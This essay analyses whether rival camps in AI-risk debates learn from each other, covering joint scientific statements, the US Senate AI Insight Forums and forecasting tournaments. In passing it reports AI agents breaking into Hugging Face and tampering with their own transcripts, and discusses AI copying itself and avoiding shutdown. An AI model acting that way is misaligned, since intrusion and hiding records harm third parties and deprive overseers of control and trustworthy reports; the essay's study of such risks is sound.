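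Averages from earlier research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But the estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three fields of AI research they are based on, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, which would mean progress slows down.

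The model also leaves out limits on computing power. Chan and colleagues report that a purely software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. They do not know whether experiments do need this, and the companies hold much of the data required to find out. A sceptic and a worried researcher could both accept the question as a crux and wait for the data.

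Like the dialogues, the paper crosses a divide other than the one between the three camps. Its authors come from universities, companies and policy organisations, and six of them had also written the *Science* paper with Bengio. Chan and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan's work on the unreliability of AI agents, but neither of those two is an author. Three months earlier, Clark had co-written a report on AI's growing part in building AI, so he too had already published a view.

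### Learning or positioning

A joint statement may also be a way to gain attention, legitimacy or a say in decisions. This fits Fischer and Leifeld's account of why people join forums, and some evidence supports it. The Ditchley participants said they wanted to inform negotiations between governments, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) later cited their statement and the one from Beijing. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Yao's view that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. Singapore's organisers hoped to help people "embrace AI with confidence", which would suit a country that wants to attract AI business.

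People can learn and seek influence at the same meeting, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. Four tests help to distinguish learning from influence-seeking.

A signatory who accepts something that hurts their employer, country or reputation is probably doing more than seeking attention. Most people at Ditchley were asking others to make the sacrifices. In Beijing, Zhang Peng and Li Hang endorsed spending a third of research budgets on safety, though without a deadline or any way to check compliance. Company staff accepted similar burdens in Venice and Shanghai. The London participants risked some embarrassment by dating their forecast, but "certain state-level" capabilities is vague enough that they could deny being wrong.

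The September paper comes closest to a real concession. Pachocki put his name to an account of how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated with each other, broken into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But OpenAI had already published its own reports on the incident. The paper also suggests independent evaluations before companies use new systems internally, and options to pause particular research. These measures would bind Pachocki's and Clark's employers, but the paper only asks policymakers to "consider" them, so an author can accept that wording and later oppose every specific proposal.

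A new causal account of how harm arises suggests that somebody has learned something, whereas people who only want attention can repeat a familiar warning. The Venice participants gave such an account when they explained why testing was insufficient and added that interactions among many AI systems could create risks of their own. The Shanghai participants also did so with their claim about the behaviour of existing systems. The London participants mainly added a date and more detail to an old worry. Chan and colleagues brought together arguments that some of them had published before.

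None of the texts names a signatory who disagreed with any part of it. The September paper discusses uncertainty at length but attributes no doubt to a particular author. Readers therefore cannot distinguish a convinced signatory from one who found it awkward to refuse, although the lack of recorded dissent does not prove that anyone signed for strategic reasons.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed the Venice statement, released a risk framework in July 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators, and its staff tested 18 models against them. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, so it matches most of the Beijing list and Venice's call for warning thresholds. Because it came out within days of the Shanghai meeting, it cannot count as a result of that meeting's statement. In 2025, the Singapore participants called for developers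 to share safety information, and some developers did so the next year for a companion report on AI agents.

In the table, a clear pass earns one point and a partial pass half a point. The three texts from 2026 are too recent for the test of conduct.

| Statement | Costly concession | New causal claim | Recorded dissent | Matching conduct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
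| Beijing, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly | 1 of 4 |
| Venice, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | 2 of 4 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No | 1½ of 4 |
| London, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Too early | 1 of 3 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | ½ of 4 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Too early | 1 of 3 |
| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Too early | 1 of 3 |

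These scores are judgments, and another reader might move several of them by half a point. Even a perfect score would show only that signatories meant what they signed and perhaps that they had learned something, not that they had learned it from a rival. The Venice statement scores highest, but its new distrust of testing came from people who already feared catastrophe. Only 15 of its 31 signatories had signed the Beijing statement, so the new text may reflect new members as well as changed minds.

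The dialogues may have had more effect on officials than on the participants, as the broker hypothesis suggests. The organisers reported that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing red lines. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. But Chinese leaders had other advisers. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese engineer who is on none of the signatory lists from 2023 to 2025, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly about loss of control three months later. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, doubts that Xi used the phrase as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before his speech, suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power.

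## The United States Senate AI Insight Forums

In late 2023 the United States Senate's AI Insight Forums brought together open opponents, whereas participants in the International Dialogues mostly agreed about the danger. The Senate did not ask participants to sign anything. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held nine closed forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The session on "doomsday scenarios" included members of all three camps but lasted only two hours.

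### Nine sessions

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI and wanted to build consensus for legislation. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the participants and reports what some of them said afterwards.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | General opening session | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
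| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as health and finance | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The 165 places went to 163 people. Only Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, attended twice. Of the 108 participants in the first six sessions, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions) and 14 from universities.

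Schumer's office published his opening and closing remarks and most of the participants' written statements, which could each run to five pages. The US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of that forum's 17 participants. Outsiders depend on interviews and leaks to learn what participants said to each other.

Dividing the forums by subject kept some rivals apart, much as it did on the UN panel. Narayanan attended the fourth forum, where he argued that some AI products, such as software that screens job candidates by video, don't seem to work for anyone. He was not at the eighth, where Bengio and Russell spoke about losing control of AI.

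This also makes the agreement at some sessions hard to interpret. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports open-source software, was surprised that the sixth forum did not divide over open models. But neither Bengio nor Russell attended, nor did anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. A month later, Russell told the senators in writing that open-source language models "dramatically" increased a list of risks.

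### The doomsday session

Schumer began the eighth forum by asking each participant for their p(doom) and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put his p(doom) in the double digits. Russell rejected the question, saying that people are deciding what will happen and not just predicting it. Several others said zero. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

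A number without reasons gives an opponent little to learn from. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng gave his reasons on paper. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, broke one extinction scenario into steps and multiplied their probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Here p₁ is the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, p₂ is the chance that other AI systems fail to expose or stop it, and p₃ is the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. The calculation covers a hundred years. Ng offered the figures as upper estimates and called the calculation an illustration.

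The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A system that could deceive its developers might also deceive other AI systems, which would raise p₂. With invented figures of 20%, 50% and 50%, a worried expert would get 5%. Comparing the two calculations step by step would show where the experts disagreed. It would also show that Ng's scenario leaves out the gradual loss of control that Bengio (2023) described in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, in which organisations hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. That could happen without any system choosing to wipe out humanity.

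The participants also disagreed about priorities. According to Okezue Bell, who leads the organisation Fidutam, one of the most contentious topics was whether human-level AI should be the main doomsday scenario. Janet Haven directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies AI's social effects. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that hypothetical AI threats were unfalsifiable and did not call for a separate approach to regulation. Bourgon recalls in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that he took the opposite view at the forum, saying that general AI systems would be different and that the usual approach would not work.

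They were much closer on policy instruments. Haven wanted mandatory testing and reporting, which she thought would also reveal new dangers as they emerged. Bourgon wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government. Ng wanted Congress to fund agencies to quantify the risks. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for human-level AI and plan what to do if anyone built it. All four favoured measuring AI's abilities or risks. But participants submitted their statements before they met, so the forum cannot have produced this agreement.

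Both sides showed signs of the devil shift. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Ng had written that non-profits had a financial incentive to invent "phantoms", and that large companies promoted fear to get rules that would shut out competitors. Both may have been partly right about motives, but someone who thinks money explains an opponent's view has less reason to examine the argument for it.

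Participants told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the theory that companies were using fear to capture regulators. But Ng wrote a week later that he was still nervous about regulatory capture.

### Before and after the session

Russell's and Bengio's positions were public well before December. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell drew openly on his July testimony to a public Senate hearing, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), and again asked how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for the same hearing, Bengio said that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level abilities. In December he gave the range of their estimates as a few years to a few decades. Neither Russell nor Bengio was noticeably more candid in writing for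 the closed forum, but they had little reason to be, since the Senate published the statements.

The best evidence of Ng's views is *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023), which he wrote afterwards. In it, he again called the risk of accidental extinction "vanishingly small". He had told GPT-4 to reduce carbon emissions and given it a function that supposedly started a nuclear war. GPT-4 never used the function, despite many attempts with different prompts. This is some evidence about GPT-4, but Bourgon had already written that existing systems posed no existential threat. Ng and Bourgon disagreed about future systems, and the experiment provided little evidence about those.

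Ng thought the deliberate use of AI to make biological weapons deserved more study, though he doubted that AI would help much. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole:

T = (1 − f) + f/s

T is the share of the original effort that remains, f is the share of the work that the tool helps with, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that work. If f is 10%, at least 90% of the effort remains however good the tool is. But T doesn't measure who is able to do the work. If a terrorist lacks only one piece of knowledge, a tool that supplies it could matter a great deal.

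Ng wrote that if AI turned out to reveal classified or hard-to-find knowledge, there would be a case for keeping such data out of training sets. That proposal was not in his statement to the Senate, but Haven's statement had a similar one, that openness about training data would help developers decide what to exclude so that models did not produce blueprints for chemical weapons. Ng may have picked up the idea from her or someone else in the room, which would be a small case of cross-coalition learning, or he may have held it all along. He credited nobody with it, and the people he praised were the senators and their staff.

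Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, changed his position on a narrower point. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) claimed that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Russell and Bourgon had each told the same forum in writing that nobody understood how the models worked. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), by writers from Bourgon's institute, reports that Casado later backed away from the claim when pressed. These writers are his opponents, and it is unclear whether he ever believed the claim or only signed a careless sentence. The correction seems to have come from public criticism after the forum, which was possible because his statement was public.

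### Judged as a professionalized forum

The Insight Forums had the prestige of a professionalized forum. More than 65 senators attended the first, as did Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Senators soon lost interest, and only two besides the hosts attended any part of the doomsday session, but the experts still accepted their invitations.

The professional norms were much weaker. Schumer asked participants to discuss the risks in concrete and sober terms, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), but he was a party leader preparing legislation, not a neutral scientific chair. Seventeen people shared two hours, which left about seven minutes each if the senators never spoke. Participants had no common body of data to assess, and each group met once. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity who attended the fourth forum, said she did not have enough time to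 raise her hand again.

The forums are therefore a poor test of the forum hypothesis, which would predict little learning between rivals from a single short meeting.

Schumer nevertheless announced agreement at the end of the eighth forum. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points on which "we can all agree". The first was that AI is the ultimate dual-use technology, which he had already said in his opening remarks. The second was that competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer, under certain conditions. Bengio, however, had just warned in writing that releasing the most capable models could be catastrophic. The last was that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, although Haven had argued that technical alignment cannot show whether a system's purpose is just. Schumer was probably summing up a compromise he hoped the participants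 would accept, though some of them may have changed their minds within two hours.

### Open and closed doors

The main argument for holding the forums in private is that people speak more candidly, and Miller reports that the format did let participants speak more freely than at a hearing. It may also have reduced hostility. Marc Andreessen, Casado's partner, came to the second forum a week after publishing a manifesto that appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. A participant told VentureBeat that Andreessen was provocative but that the debate was healthy. Schumer told reporters after the eighth forum that the panellists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

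People can be calm without being candid, though. A concession that someone made in the room but would not have made in public would be better evidence of candour. None of the first-hand accounts describes one, but participants would have been least likely to repeat such a concession to a journalist. They also gave interviews soon afterwards, so they still had a public audience in mind.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". About 60% of the participants in the first forum were prominent figures from such companies. At the ninth, most participants came from technology and defence firms, alongside two civil liberties groups and one union. Without a transcript, outsiders cannot check whether senators heard a good answer to the companies' claims. Outside the forums, Casado interviewed Young, one of the hosts, at a summit held by Casado's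 firm, which posted the transcript in March 2024 as *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024).

Holding the forums in private probably affected learning between rivals less than the time available did, but it made any learning almost impossible to detect. The organisers could have published a summary of the arguments without names, which would have protected most of the participants' privacy and still shown whether anyone answered Ng's calculation.

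### The roadmap and the senators

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap, as *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They also wanted a privacy law, transparency requirements and protection from discriminatory uses of AI, according to *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024). But they proposed few specific regulations, as The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* (2024) noted.

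*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap but most reactions were negative. The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups published a shadow report that called for binding rules against AI's present harms. Congress adopted neither the roadmap nor the shadow report's proposals, and it had passed no general AI law by January 2025, when its term ended and Republicans took control of the Senate.

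Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said that many of the more than 80 recommendations matched the Chamber's own. This overlap fits the critics' suspicion of company influence but does not prove it. One matching recommendation was a national AI research resource, which the CREATE AI Act would establish. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) lists Heinrich and Rounds among the bill's sponsors. They had introduced it before the first forum, so neither the companies nor the worried scientists needed to persuade them to support it there.

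The broker hypothesis predicts that officials may learn from technical information even when the rival camps do not. Some senators said they had learned from the forums. Schumer told the last session that "we have learned a great deal about AI" (Fortune, 2023). Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected little from the first forum but said she learned a lot. Young had expected more disagreement about the role of government, so he at least revised his view of the politics.

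None of them named a belief about AI that had changed, so these remarks only weakly support the broker hypothesis. Schumer had published a policy framework in June, three months before the first forum, and senators could cite the experts to support what they already wanted. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* proposed a better long-term measure, which is whether lawmakers and staff who regularly meet experts build on what they know to write informed policy. By that measure, the staff may have gained more than the senators, most of whom missed most of the sessions.

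## Measured exchanges between worried and sceptical forecasters

Nobody recorded what participants in the Insight Forums believed beforehand, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has organised two long exchanges about AI risk in which people stated their beliefs as numbers. In both, worried and sceptical participants barely moved towards each other. In November 2025 prominent members of the two camps published an essay listing eleven points of agreement, but they had probably held most of those views before they met.

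### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 volunteer participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various risks. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would "persuade others to change their views". Participants first forecast alone and eventually debated in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters.

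Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts for dates after 2030, which gave people a reason to understand their rivals, though not to agree with them.

The table gives the median estimates for AI at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

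| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the AI experts still rated a catastrophe by 2100 more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the earlier hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together make their forecasts converge.

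Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have barely changed their forecasts because they looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, instead of sifting the evidence methodically. This is tempting when a forecast is so distant that nobody will be embarrassed if it is wrong. They also point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people overestimated how high the other participants' long-run forecasts were. This mistake differs from the devil shift because they thought other people's views were closer to their own than they really were.

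Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical reasons. They had argued mostly in written comment threads with about a dozen near-anonymous users. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the question. Another wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

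According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament had some of the norms of a professionalized forum, since participants had to give reasons and could win prizes for good ones, but it lacked the prestige that makes experts feel obliged to stay.

### How the early forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about language models' scores on standard tests, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%,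 and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which AI achieved in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

However, experts were no more accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply extending the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with views on long-run risk. Worried experts can fairly say that sceptical forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't prove the experts right about the risk by 2100.

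Faster progress might not have brought the groups together. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI before 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
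| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The estimates come from small, slightly different groups of respondents, and the wording of the questions varied a little. Still, agreeing on when AGI will arrive would apparently remove only part of the disagreement. A longer period removes more of it. The result depends on how the gap is measured, because in percentage points it grew from about 1.8 in the first row to 4 in the last.

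### Eleven worried and eleven sceptical people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. As the institute reports in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited two groups of eleven people, one sceptical and one worried, who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to extinction risks.

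For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, both far more than anyone had at the Senate's doomsday session.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. The institute's cautious conclusion that neither group had substantially updated towards the other still seems right.

 

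Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard in the project. The median of eleven people is the sixth-ranked answer, so one or two people could account for the whole five-point fall. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. There was no comparison group to show how much.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. One reader disagreed, noting that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

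Scholars in other fields report more change from such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These are self-reports, which may be unreliable. But the scholars could also run studies together and look at the results, whereas no study run in 2023 could show what AI will do by 2100. The data hypothesis would therefore lead us to expect more change among the scholars.

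### The search for cruxes

The two groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, gives an example of a question that fails as a crux. A forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. If the attack happened, her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3%, so the question has no value for her.

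One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Years of AI progress without such a demonstration would reassure the worried group.

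Yet the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. The institute has its own measures of a question's quality, but a simpler calculation helps to explain why the figure is so small. Suppose that a worried person gives a crux event the probability q₁ and a sceptic gives it q₂. Let u₁ and u₂ be how many points higher each person's risk estimate would be if the event happened than if it did not. If the true chance of the event lies halfway between q₁ and q₂, the gap should shrink on average by:

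N = ½(q₁ − q₂)(u₁ + u₂)

In an example with invented numbers, the worried person thinks the event is 40% likely and would put the risk at 29% if it happened and 14% if it did not, so her present estimate is 20%. The sceptic thinks the event is 10% likely and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and zero otherwise, so his present estimate is 0.1%. Their probabilities for the event differ by 0.3, and the event would make a difference of 15 points to her risk estimate and 1 point to his, a total of 16. N is therefore ½ × 0.3 × 16, or 2.4 points of the 19.9-point gap between their present estimates.

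If both thought the event equally likely, N would be zero, even if the event would greatly alarm them. A crux can be expected to bring people's views closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. In the tournament, however, the people most and least concerned about AI had agreed surprisingly closely on 45 short-run indicators.

The two groups also tended to want different evidence, so what settled one group's doubts would often not persuade the other. The worried group's best cruxes concerned alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. The widely discussed topics of near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

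Some relevant evidence has since emerged, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether such demonstrations change the sceptics' views as much as they predicted.

### Longer horizons and different worldviews

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the disagreement came from longer-run expectations and worldviews. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

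The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do severe harm in that time, including extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being. A forum that asked only about this century would therefore exaggerate how much the groups disagree. Many sceptics also regarded even their own low forecasts for existential risk as worryingly high.

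The two groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the results objected that this is a difference of worldview only if the worried group reasons the same way about other subjects. Otherwise, the reader argued, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

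Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would have expected forecasters' beliefs to change little, because estimates of existential risk belong to the policy core and assumptions about how fast the world changes are even more general. The two exchanges are therefore good evidence that policy core beliefs are hard to change. They are a weaker test of whether rivals can learn from each other about secondary beliefs, because participants already agreed on many of the narrower questions.

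### How far experts move without a dialogue

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI without bringing them together to debate, so it can serve as a rough baseline for what happens to experts' views when nobody organises an exchange. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted, in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026, how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. They used a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

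Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them more than halved in about nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. If the two groups had held a dialogue in that period, its organisers could easily have attributed the narrowing to it.

About a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, but at that rate we might expect five or six changes of that size in a forum of 22 people without any persuasion. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. People that uncertain could easily change their minds when new systems appear.

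The baseline is imperfect because the scale measures AI's impact rather than its danger, and because panellists could read the institute's published results between surveys. Experts and superforecasters are also not the same groups as the worried and the sceptical. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did.

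### The authors of AI 2027 and of AI as Normal Technology

The joint essay of November 2025 involved fewer people, but they included some of the best-known advocates on each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology had appeared in the same month. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

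Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists the eleven points. It uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| What they agreed on | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology that spreads gradually | Whether AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
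| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it, or whether it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether the flaws will take about ten years to fix or much longer |
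| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
| Current AI should not control critical systems on its own | Whether people might hand over more once AI is rigorously shown to be safe |
| Developers should be transparent, and independent auditors should test their systems | No dispute stated |
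| Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | No dispute stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No dispute stated |
| A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause such a jump or run into other bottlenecks |

Some of these points are easy for both sides to accept. Strong AGI, as they define it, could hardly be a normal technology, and saying that AI "may" still fail at booking a flight in 2029 rules out almost nothing. The policy points have more substance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations often miss misalignment, and the *AI 2027* team accepts that spreading AI through the economy can make society more resilient. Support for audits, whistleblower protection and reporting rules is a secondary belief about policy instruments, the kind of belief on which the framework predicts rivals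 will agree most easily.

Most of this agreement seems to have existed before the two sides talked. The discussion began when Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini attended a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Each side had apparently assumed that the other had very different expectations for the next few years. Correcting that assumption helped them understand each other better, but it did not require anyone to change a forecast.

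Kokotajlo may have been able to sign the statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 only because he had changed his mind. His median date for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and by November it was 2030. Over the same period, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. All three moved towards the sceptics, but the Asterisk essay attributes the shift to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, so they apparently learned from these rather than from a rival.

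The larger dispute continued. Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side by the AI Futures Project, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

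The joint essay contains a promising crux. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if strong AGI arrives within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. But both sides expected much the same from the next few years, so evidence from those years was unlikely to bring their views much closer, as the calculation for cruxes suggests. The authors are working together on measures that could distinguish earlier between the two futures they predict.

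### From probabilities to policy

Participants in these exchanges were not drafting laws or dividing budgets, and a superforecaster who raised her estimate put no employer or ally at risk. That should have made it easier for participants to change their minds, so outside pressure is a less plausible explanation for the lack of movement than it would be on an official panel. Social ties may still have mattered, since both groups in the adversarial collaboration found it highly informative whether their own peers would become more or less worried over time.

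The volunteers were also unusual. Many were willing to spend dozens of hours debating existential risk for modest rewards, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who had never thought about existential risk might have changed their forecasts more, or refused to give any.

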